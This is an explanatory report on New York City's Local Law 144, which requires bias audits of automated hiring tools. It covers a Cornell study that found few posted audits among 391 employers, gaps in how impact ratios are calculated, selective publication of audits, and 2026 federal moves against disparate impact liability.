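# "Null Compliance": what a study of 391 employers showed about New York City's hiring-algorithm audit law

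## What Local Law 144 requires and what it leaves to employers

In late 2023, a team from Cornell University, the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit Consumer Reports searched the websites of 391 employers for documents that New York City's Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) call this uncertainty "null compliance", which is also the title of their paper.

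Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), the law's term for software that employers use to screen job applicants and employees up for promotion. An employer may use an AEDT in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and told candidates about the tool. According to Wright and colleagues, New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and enforces the law.

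### From bill to enforcement

Laurie Cumbo, then majority leader of the City Council, sponsored the bill in early 2020. Her first version would have required developers selling hiring tools in the city to show a bias audit from the past year and offer buyers a yearly audit at no extra cost, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NYC Considers Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Hiring*. The version that the Council passed on November 10, 2021 (by 38 votes to 4, according to the trade association CDIA) made employers responsible instead. To explain the change, Wright and colleagues point to the limits of municipal power, saying that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. Cumbo's first version, however, would have reached those developers through their sales in the city. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and it became law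 that December.

In November 2020, twelve civil rights, labor and civil society groups told Cumbo in a letter that they could not support the bill as it stood (published by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project as *RE: Int. 1894-2020*, 2020). They objected that the definition of a covered tool was too narrow, that the bill set no penalty for selling or using a biased tool, and that applicants had no right to sue under it. They also wanted employers to report audit results to the city's Commission on Human Rights. The Council adopted their demand for independent auditors, but the law as passed sets no penalty for using a biased tool, creates no new right to sue and requires no report to any public body.

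The law took effect on January 1, 2023, but enforcement started six months later. DCWP published draft rules in September 2022, and more than 270 people attended the November hearing, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. In December the department put off enforcement until April 15, citing the volume of comments, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported. It issued a second draft that month and held another hearing in January. The department issued the final rule in April 2023 and delayed enforcement again. A DCWP spokesman gave July 5 as the new date, according to SHRM's *NYC AI Bias Law's Enforcement Date Postponed*.

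### The duties to audit, publish and notify

Secondary accounts of the law differ on several points, so this section relies on the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which contains the law, its rules and an official FAQ.

The audit must be no more than a year old whenever the employer uses the tool. An auditor is not independent if they helped build, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor (the company that supplies the tool), or have a financial stake in either. DCWP does not approve auditors.

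Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit, or a link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each group. It also gives the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The employer must keep the summary up for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

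Employers must give candidates who live in the city a transparency notice at least ten business days before using an AEDT on them. The notice must include the fact that the employer will use an AEDT and the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can put the notice in the job posting, send it by mail or email, or place it on the employment section of its website. A website notice need not mention any particular job, so an employer can post it once, wait ten business days and then use the tool for every later opening. Employers must also disclose the type and source of the data the tool collects and how long they keep the data.

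These duties apply to jobs at an office in the city, even part time, and to remote jobs associated with such an office. They cover screening at any stage of hiring or promotion, including early resume reviews. They do not cover software that searches a resume bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

### How an audit measures bias

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group's candidates whom the tool moves forward. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate gives the impact ratio:

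impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule in US employment law, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of disparate impact, meaning a much worse outcome for one group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8. If 39 of them had advanced, it would have been 0.78. Wright and colleagues stress that the four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb: a ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny but does not prove illegal discrimination, and a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee safety.

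Many tools only score candidates, so there are no selections to count. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its candidates who score above the median of the whole sample, and divides that rate by the highest rate of any group. DCWP's first draft compared average scores instead, but the second draft dropped that method. A ratio of averages depends on the scale of the scores. For example, adding 100 points to everyone's score moves the ratio toward 1 without changing their ranking.

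The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal larger disparities. In a hypothetical example in the rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.82, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The rule requires no calculation for age or disability.

### Which tools count

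These requirements apply only if the software is an AEDT. A computer must at least partly determine the inputs and their relative importance, so a formula whose inputs and weights a person sets by hand does not qualify. The harder condition is that the employer must use the software to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DCWP's rule limits that phrase to three situations, any one of which is enough. DCWP gave an example of each in *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023).

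- The employer chooses "to rely solely on a simplified output", such as a score or ranking. For instance, resume software alone determines who gets an interview.
- The employer considers several criteria, but the output is "weighted more than any other criterion in the set". For instance, recruiters and software both score applicants, and the software's score counts for more.
- The employer uses the output "to overrule conclusions derived from other factors including human decision-making". For instance, recruiters pick ten people to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

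Whether the law applies depends partly on how an employer uses the software. Suppose a bank and a retailer lease the same resume-scoring tool. The bank gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's rating and a skills test 30% each. Because the score outweighs every other criterion, the bank must have the tool audited, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The retailer weights the three criteria equally, so it has no obligations under Local Law 144 unless it lets the score overrule the other two. Someone who applied to both would still get the same score, and a low one could lead either employer to reject them. Wright and colleagues make the same point about identical models used by different employers.

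Recruiters usually don't give a score a fixed percentage weight. They may glance at it, read the resume and form an overall impression, and the rule provides no method for working out how much the score weighed. DCWP advised employers to keep records of their tools and how they used them, but only as a compliance tip. The rule also doesn't require an employer that considers itself exempt to tell anyone or give reasons. Someone who finds no audit on the retailer's website therefore cannot tell whether the retailer is exempt or breaking the law.

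### The dispute over the definition

Critics raised this problem while DCWP was still writing the rule. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* argued that the draft covered only tools that replace human judgment entirely or predominantly, while the Council had also meant to cover tools that assist it. Most commercial tools sort and score applicants before a person decides, so the institute suspected that most people scored by an algorithm would be unprotected. The city's FAQ partly addresses this concern by counting screening even when a person makes the final choice, but the tool must still dominate or overrule the judgment at the screening step.

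Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analyzed the 46 public comments from January 2023. Vendors and hiring platforms generally found the law too broad and onerous. Civil society groups, some of the study's own authors among them, found it too narrow, and often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" criterion so that employers could not declare themselves out of scope. Industry commenters wanted it kept, and it stayed. (The phrase is in the law itself, so DCWP could define it by rule but could hardly delete it.)

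DCWP clearly narrowed the definition once during drafting. The September 2022 version included using a tool to "overrule or modify" other conclusions. By December, DCWP had removed "or modify", explaining that it wanted the definition to be "focused". Software that moves an applicant from third to sixth place on a recruiter's list modifies the recruiter's conclusion, but arguably does not overrule it. The January comments came too late to explain this change, but interviewees who knew the drafting process told Groves and colleagues that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed it until most companies considered their tools exempt. That seems plausible, but it rests on 16 interviews and the public comments rather than on a count of companies.

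Both drafts of the rule covered only software that developers had refined through cross-validation or with training and testing data. The final rule dropped this condition, which brought more software into scope.

### Other gaps in the text

When a tool clearly qualifies, the law makes the employer responsible for the bias audit, even though the employer probably did not build the model. The City of New York states in its FAQ that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool", but a vendor may commission one. Each employer posts its own audit summary and there is no central repository, so anyone who wants an overall picture has to search one website at a time.

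The law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require employers to fix or stop using a biased tool. An employer can meet the audit requirement with a ratio of 0.33 as well as with 1.0, provided it publishes the figure. Federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the Commission on Human Rights.

Auditors may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. In DCWP's sample audit of a resume screener, Native American or Alaska Native women are the only one of 14 combinations of sex and race with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They are 17 of 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%, so an auditor could drop the only figure that would attract attention. The exemption has a decent statistical reason, because one person can change a small group's ratio substantially. Seven of the 17 women advanced, and one more would have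 raised their ratio to about 0.90. The summary must still justify the exclusion and give the group's size and selection or scoring rate, so a determined reader could work out the missing ratio.

An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The rule sets no minimum contribution, and the employers need not be hiring for similar jobs. Pooling can therefore hide a disparity at one employer. For example, an employer that advances 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.4. If its data are pooled with data from employers that advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the published ratio is 0.94. When there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP has set no requirements.

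Candidates may ask to avoid the software, but the employer may refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles them to an accommodation. The law requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". Some accounts call this a right to opt out, although the rule states that nothing in it "requires an employer or employment agency to provide an alternative selection process".

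### Penalties

The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and for each further violation on the same day. Each later violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500, the range that accounts of the law often give for every violation. Within those limits, the Rules of the City of New York's *Automated Employment Decision Tools Penalty Schedule* sets fines of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for a third or later one, with higher amounts for the first two if the employer defaults. The fines for second and later violations apply to repeat violations of the same provision within two years, where the employer has pleaded guilty, lost the case or settled.

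Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues give a "theoretical maximum" of $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365). But the fine for the first day is capped at $500, so using one unaudited tool for a year can cost at most $546,500. Missing notices are separate violations, and the law can be read as counting one for each candidate who was not notified, so an employer's total could be higher.

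## The search of 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues began collecting audit reports in July 2023, a week after enforcement started. Within a month they had 19 reports, 14 from employers and 5 from vendors. They used this pilot to plan a larger search and added the employers they had found to its list.

### How the team chose employers and searched

Most of the list came from Cornell's careers office, which had data on where the classes of 2021 and 2022 went to work. The team included the 568 employers that had hired at least one communication or information science major, or at least two graduates of any major. It added the pilot's employers and the country's top 100 internship providers, then removed businesses in states far from New York and those with no US presence. That left 511 employers, from which the team drew 391 at random.

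The searchers were 155 Cornell undergraduates earning extra credit in a large lecture course. After an hour of training, they searched as a job seeker would, looking through each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes. They noted whether the employer had openings in New York City and saved screenshots, links and files of anything that might relate to the law. They did not apply for jobs, because the team wanted to protect the students from any adverse consequences.

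The searches ran in two rounds from October 24 to November 9, 2023. In the first round, each student searched one employer, and two students covered each employer. In the second, each student searched three more employers, with less overlap. At four searches each, the 155 students made at most 620 searches, so at least 162 of the 391 employers were searched only once.

The students had instructions to record anything plausible, so the researchers then checked their finds and removed the false positives. Only 31% of the documents that students had recorded as possible audit reports were audit reports. Finally, Consumer Reports emailed the employers in two rounds to ask whether the team had missed anything. The second round included a survey, which was open from December 19 to January 10.

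### What they found

| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Transparency notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The employers with New York openings are more informative, because an employer that isn't hiring in the city has no applicants there to notify. Catacora (2024), in *Almost Everyone Is Ignoring NYC’s AI Hiring Law*, names Morgan Stanley, Pfizer, Cigna and Paramount among the employers that posted.

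Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Another seven had posted an audit report but no notice, and two had posted a notice but no audit report. The seven may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. The two missing audit reports are harder to explain, although the students may have overlooked them. Wright and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that even employers that accept that the law applies to them do not fully comply.

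Twenty-six employers completed the survey, about 7% of the sample. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. One said it had chosen not to use AEDTs for New York jobs to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere.

The survey is weak evidence about how many employers the law covers. An employer breaking the law has little reason to answer questions about it, and the 23 may include both employers with no hiring software and employers that had decided their software was exempt. But the two extra reports show that trained searchers could miss a posted document.

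### What a job seeker would run into

On average, students clicked through 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, and they often ran out of time. Some employers put the documents in the website footer or a careers FAQ, and others behind a drop-down menu or in a PDF. On large employers' sites, students had to tell these documents apart from privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and reports on bias in pay. One student "spent a lot of time sifting through information" on the site of a company that claimed to minimize unconscious bias, and found nothing.

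Some of the documents were confusing. One employer posted an audit report under a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an AEDT. Several others posted statements that students took for transparency notices, but in which the employers denied using AEDTs or relying on them alone. Considering other criteria alongside a tool's score doesn't exempt an employer, because the law also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion.

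The law relies on applicants using this information to avoid biased tools, which should push employers toward fairer ones. But the reports consisted mostly of tables of rates and impact ratios, and Wright and colleagues judged that none explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The law doesn't even require a report to explain that a lower ratio means a worse result for the group. Only three of the notices mentioned what types of data the employer collected and used.

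Even an applicant who understood the numbers would have nothing to compare them with, because no law makes employers publish the same figures for human reviewers. Suppose a woman reads that a tool's impact ratio for women is 0.85, and the employer offers a human review instead. She has no way to find out whether the recruiters' own ratio is higher or lower.

More experienced searchers also struggled. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for audit reports. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where two of them work, helped build a public tracker of the reports and asked readers to send in any that were missing, according to the ACLU of Florida.

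### Seven explanations for a missing document

Wright and colleagues stress that null compliance describes what the public knows and is not a third status an employer can have. (In accounting and some other fields, the phrase means no compliance at all.)

"Null Compliance" lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, more than one of which may apply. The legal consequences given here follow from the law's requirements and are not part of that list.

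1. The employer does not use an AEDT, so it owes nobody an audit or a notice.
2. The employer uses an AEDT but does not know about the law. It is breaking the law if it has no current audit.
3. The employer uses hiring software but has decided that the law does not cover it. This is lawful only if the employer has applied the definition correctly.
4. The employer accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one. It may not use the tool in the meantime.
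5. The employer has had an audit done but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk. It is breaking the law if it still uses the tool.
6. The employer has had an audit done and sends its notices by email or post. This is lawful, but it explains only a missing notice, because the audit summary must be online.
7. The employer has posted the documents somewhere hard to find. The rule requires a "clear and conspicuous" place for the audit summary, so hiding it well could itself be a violation.

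Nobody has measured how common each reason is, but people who work with employers have described several. *New York City’s Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (Steinhardt, 2024) reports that Ben Fichter, whose firm ConductorAI has audited tools for a few dozen vendors, said many employers consider themselves exempt because their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making". That is the wrong test, so if Fichter is right, some employers are breaking the law because they have misread it. However, Fichter sells audits and gave no figures.

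Amanda Blair, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, told SHRM about a "wait-and-see approach." Because disclosure invites scrutiny, she said, an employer may prefer to wait until the city seriously enforces the law and its scope becomes clearer. Auditors have also reported that some clients paid for audits but did not post them.

Other employers seem to have given up the tools. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, had heard of employers dropping AI processes they used before the law, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Bradford Newman of Baker McKenzie said much the same of some clients in *'Everyone Ignores' New York City's Workplace AI Law* (Ottaway, 2024). An employer that stops using AEDTs in the city has complied, but its website may not show that it stopped.

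### Why there is no violation rate

The team could not calculate a violation rate because it did not know how many of the employers used an AEDT, or how many of those had failed to meet the law's requirements.

Of the 267 employers with New York openings, 14 had posted audit reports. If those 14 were the only ones using AEDTs, every covered employer had posted an audit. If 140 employers used AEDTs, 10% of them had posted one, and if all 267 did, 5% had. The search results fit all three cases. Lead author Lucas Wright said in DailyAI's *Few companies apply New York's new automated AI hiring law* (2024), "we can only make claims about compliance with the law, not non-compliance."

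Even the 14 may include employers that the law does not cover. The employer that posted a report while denying that its tool was an AEDT may be one of these employers. Wright and colleagues point out that a firm may post an audit in case the law applies, or to look better than its competitors. Auditors also have a commercial reason to sell audits to firms that don't need them.

Wright and colleagues know of no reliable figure for the share of employers that use AEDTs, although surveys suggest that AI in recruitment is widespread. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and contrasted this with an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. The gap between the two figures is not a violation rate, because a company can use such software to organize applications without scoring anyone, and the law covers a score only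 if it carries enough weight in the decision.

Still, more than 14 of the 267 employers probably let software weigh heavily in screening, so some of the others were probably breaking the law. The study can't show whether that means ten employers or two hundred.

### How the press read the result

The Wall Street Journal covered the study in January 2024 under a headline ending "So Far, Few Companies Are Following It", as listed in Benton Institute's *New York City Passed an AI Hiring Law* (2024). Later accounts were often blunter. PYMNTS's *NYC Companies Shirk Algorithm Transparency Mandate in Hiring* (2024) described the sample as roughly 400 companies "utilizing" AEDTs, of which only 18 had published results. The word "utilizing" is wrong, because the team chose employers without knowing whether they used AEDTs.

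Ottaway wrote that the study found that most New York employers "have opted out of complying". Maurer (2024), in *New York City AI Law Is a Bust*, wrote that employers appeared to be "largely ignoring" the law. Both imply that the employers had obligations and disregarded them, which the study could not establish.

Some people quoted in the coverage were more precise. Reid Skibell, a lawyer, told Ottaway that an employer can "unilaterally opt out of it by deciding that the law doesn't apply". That fairly describes how the law works in practice, although an employer that decides wrongly is still violating it. Steinhardt reported that Jacob Metcalf, one of the study's authors, said employers had "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law covered them.

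Consumer Reports was a partner in the study, and its *New Research* argues that the law was falling far short of its goals but explains that a missing audit did not necessarily mean a company was breaking the law. Both can be true, because job seekers could learn almost nothing from the law even if every employer obeyed it.

The paper may have contributed to the confusion. Wright and colleagues write of "surprisingly low rates of affirmative compliance" and give percentages, but also say they cannot estimate the share of employers in compliance. Someone who sees only "5%" could easily assume that the other 95% broke the law.

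### Limits of the search

The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The true number of employers giving notice could therefore be well above 13, but this problem does not affect the audit count.

The sample also leans toward employers that hire Cornell graduates, mostly for professional jobs. Wright and colleagues caution that employers elsewhere in the job market may differ in how they use AEDTs and how open they are about them. The results may not hold for retail or warehouse work, for example.

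The pilot could have inflated the count of audit reports, because the team added the pilot's 14 employers to its list after finding that they had posted audits. If all 14 were among the 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them on average (14 × 391/511 ≈ 10.7). They could then account for more than half of the 18 reports. Without them, there would be about 7 reports among 380 employers, or just under 2%.

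This is an inference from the paper's figures. Wright and colleagues do not report how many pilot employers were in the draw or discuss their effect on the count. Some of the 14 may have qualified anyway, as employers of Cornell graduates or as top internship providers, and the team may have removed others because of their location. In a similar list compiled without the pilot, probably between 2% and 5% of employers would have had a visible audit report.

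Other searches also found few reports, though their counts differed. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* in September 2023 that searches and tips from lawyers and auditors had turned up five companies' results, although the pilot had already found 14 employers. Columbia News Service reported that the public tracker listed 25 companies by September 2024, two of which had since removed their reports. Gerchick and colleagues eventually found reports from 31 organizations, including some vendors.

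These counts overlap, partly because the researchers compared lists. But Gerchick and colleagues found only 31 organizations, even though they had far more time than the students and were not limited to 391 employers. So hard-to-find web pages probably explain only a small part of the 373 missing audit reports.

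## What the published bias audits contain and what was withheld

The Cornell team found audit reports from 18 employers. Some of these employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 distinct reports. These contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

Wright and colleagues write that 96% of the reports had ratios above 0.8, but this does not match their count. All but nine of the 386 ratios were above 0.8, which is 97.7% of ratios, not of reports. The error is small, but Gerchick and colleagues repeat the 96% figure in their own paper.

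The reports also omitted 20% of the ratios because the group concerned made up less than 2% of the data, which the rule allows. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. The auditing firm Holistic AI gave no impact ratios by race or ethnicity in its audit for the property company Lendlease.

### Why half the audits can have a low ratio

Gerchick and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 44 reports that employers and vendors had published by early November 2024. A report can cover several tools or job positions, and the team counted each as a separate audit, for a total of 116. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits.

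The 53% is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and the 2.3% is the share of all ratios that were low, so both can be correct. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. The nine low ratios behind the 2.3% could have come from as few as one of the Cornell study's 13 reports (8%) or as many as nine (69%). The two collections also differ, since the larger one includes vendors' own reports and a second year of audits.

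All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues also treated each breakdown (by sex, by race or by both) as a separate set of results, and 23% of these sets had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-White applicants had less than four-fifths of the rate of a group of White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

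The 53% is not the share of tools or employers with a biased result, because a report that covers many positions counts many times and some results appear in more than one report. Chance also affects the figure. The impact ratio compares every group with whichever group did best, and a small group can do best by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that disparate impact analysts traditionally choose the protected group before they see the data, and that without this step the test's statistical validity goes "out the window".

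Other calculations made the tools look better. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate of any group. DCI Consulting Group did most of these audits, on tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI's way of combining data sometimes led it to compare groups with one that did not have the highest rate. This can matter near the threshold, because a group with a selection rate of 0.40 has a ratio of 0.80 against a group at 0.50 but 0.73 against one at 0.55.

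### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In several, it was missing for a large majority of applicants. The impact ratios exclude these applicants.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applicants + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

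Suppose a tool selected 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the top group's selection rate is 0.5. The group's published impact ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not have a known group.

- If all 50 belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate is 45/150 = 0.30 and the ratio is 0.6.
- If all 50 belong to this group and the tool selected them all, the selection rate is 95/150 ≈ 0.63 and the ratio is about 1.27.

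The true ratio behind the published 0.9 could therefore be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27. At 1.27, the group's rate would be higher than the top group's, making it the new benchmark. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, even a little missing data can make almost any ratio possible.

Of the ratios for which the team could calculate a lower bound, 70% had one below 0.8. Each lower bound assumes the worst case for one group, and these worst cases cannot all be true at once because the same 50 people cannot all be Asian and all be Black.

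The share falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones. For example, if the group above makes up a fifth of known applicants, it gets 10 of the 50, and its ratio could be as low as 0.82, if the tool rejected all 10, or as high as 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that people who withhold their race or sex resemble those who give it, so they don't treat 28% as the better figure. Both percentages show how many of the ratios could fall below 0.8 once the missing applicants are counted. They don't estimate how many tools are biased.

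The employer or vendor could often narrow the range, because the tool assessed the unknown applicants too. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the ratio in the example must lie between 0.69 and 1.08. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish how many unknown applicants the tool selected.

The rules prohibit inferred demographic data, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that some auditors still infer missing data, often by guessing race and sex from names. One client with no gender data assumed an even split because the US population is about half male and half female. Other clients had collected no data on gender or ethnicity and wrongly concluded that their tools could not be biased.

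Some published conclusions were much firmer than the data supported. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything.

### Invented data and other employers' data

Three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data, meaning records of real candidates. Another 16% used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the source for the remaining 9%.

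Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In at least one case, the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number function in Python. With enough invented applicants, about half of each group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1 however the real tool behaves. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

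Employers may pool their historical data, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in reports from different employers. JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools that probably shared some underlying analyses. For instance, some of Pfizer's results by gender matched those in a Burlington audit for interns and new graduates.

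The researchers could not establish why, but the employers may have legally pooled their data. The rule allows everyone who contributed to a pool to rely on the same audit, although Wright and colleagues argue that each employer should have a unique report because each must contribute data. If the data were pooled, a Burlington applicant who reads the report may be looking mostly at how the tool scored people who applied to other employers.

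Basic facts were often missing as well. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the audit covered. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Some of the other 12 may cover tools that employers had stopped using.

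Auditors also have wide freedom to choose data. One told Groves and colleagues that an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that their firm would never do so. Other interviewees said that some employers had done early audits in-house, which the law does not allow, arguing that another department counted as independent.

### How the median can hide bias

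Even an honest audit with complete data can miss a large disparity, because the scoring rate treats everyone above the median alike. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers set their own cutoffs, which may be much higher than the median.

Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the employer interviews the 20 people with the highest scores.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
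|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| In the top 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |

The published ratio is a perfect 1.0. But group A's chance of an interview is 15% and group B's is 5%, so the ratio in the employer's actual decisions is 0.33. The median can also overstate a disparity if two groups differ around the middle of the range but do equally well at the top.

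This problem is worst for employers that use scoring tools to pick a few people from a large pool, which is where such software is most useful. It also limits what anyone can conclude from the finding that nine of the 386 ratios were low, because a scoring tool can pass the audit and still produce a shortlist with an impact ratio far below the four-fifths threshold.

### Audits that clients did not post

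For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 people from 14 organizations between July 2023 and January 2024. A preprint reported 16 interviewees. Eleven provided audits at data science firms, law firms, consultancies and companies that sell compliance software. The others included two people who prepared companies for audits, someone who certified audits, and people with experience at hiring platforms. The researchers did not interview employers about why they had or hadn't published audits.

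"Null Compliance", which shares two authors with *Auditing Work*, reports that several auditors said in these interviews that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Auditors also said that many AEDTs on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. *Auditing Work* mentions that an employer might complete an audit without publishing it, but does not report these accounts.

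If the auditors were telling the truth, some employers withheld audits. This evidence is useful because outsiders couldn't have found it by searching websites. But Wright and colleagues don't say how many auditors reported this, how many clients were involved or what the unpublished results were. A client may have held back a bad result, or may have dropped the tool, in which case it had no duty to publish. Auditors see only the companies that hire them, and they have a commercial interest in people believing that tools need auditing. Outsiders can't check the auditors' accounts without the clients' records.

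One employer took down its report before the Cornell study began, but an archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. Wright and colleagues contacted the employer but got no reply. They note that the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

Selective publication could badly distort the public record. Suppose auditors test 100 tools and find a low ratio in 50 of them. If employers publish 10% of those audits and 90% of the rest, the public sees five audits with a low ratio and 45 without one. A low ratio then appears in only 10% of the published audits, even though half the tools have one.

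Wright and colleagues consider their nine low ratios in 386 consistent with this kind of selection, but say they cannot prove it. The larger collection makes withholding on that scale less likely. More than half of its audits had a low ratio, and with the publication rates in the example, about 91% of all tools would need a low ratio to produce that result. Milder selection is still quite possible, and employers may be more reluctant to publish a ratio of 0.4 than one of 0.78. On balance, the testimony is better evidence of withholding than the ratios are.

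### The legal risk of publishing a low ratio

An employer has a reason to withhold a bad result, because publishing it gives evidence to people who might sue under other laws. The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, would normally need to pursue a complaint to get such figures. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered a safe harbor protecting employers from liability if they publish audits under a local law. Even a ratio above 0.8 could help a plaintiff, because it does not rule out discrimination.

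A plaintiff needs more than a low ratio to win a case. Under the traditional steps described in Knappenberger (2026), *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the plaintiff must first show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose, and the plaintiff must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. A published audit helps mainly with the first step. It helps less if it uses pooled data, because the disparity may come from other employers' hiring.

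Wright and colleagues argue that lawyers may advise a client to break the city's law rather than publish an audit, since a federal or private lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines. Their example is weak. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit over software that automatically rejected older applicants, but the city could fine an employer more than that for using one unaudited tool for a year. Still, the fine for a first violation is only $375, so even a small chance of a lawsuit could make withholding the audit cheaper.

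The federal part of this risk has since fallen. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal effects "without regard to an employer's likely intent". The office would limit disparate impact liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and require plaintiffs to show that the practice itself caused the disparity.

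By October, the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

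Applicants can still sue, and a published ratio can still help them. A Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts, and withdrawing the EEOC's guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act or the state and city discrimination laws. But if judges adopt the department's reading, federal claims based on an impact ratio will become much harder to win.

Another federal proposal could affect the race and sex categories used in the audits. Local Law 144 takes these categories from the EEO-1, a form on which employers report the makeup of their workforce to the EEOC. The commission voted to publish a proposal to end these reports, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) dates the vote to July 21, 2026, with public comments due by August 24. If the form is eliminated, the city may need to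 define the categories itself.

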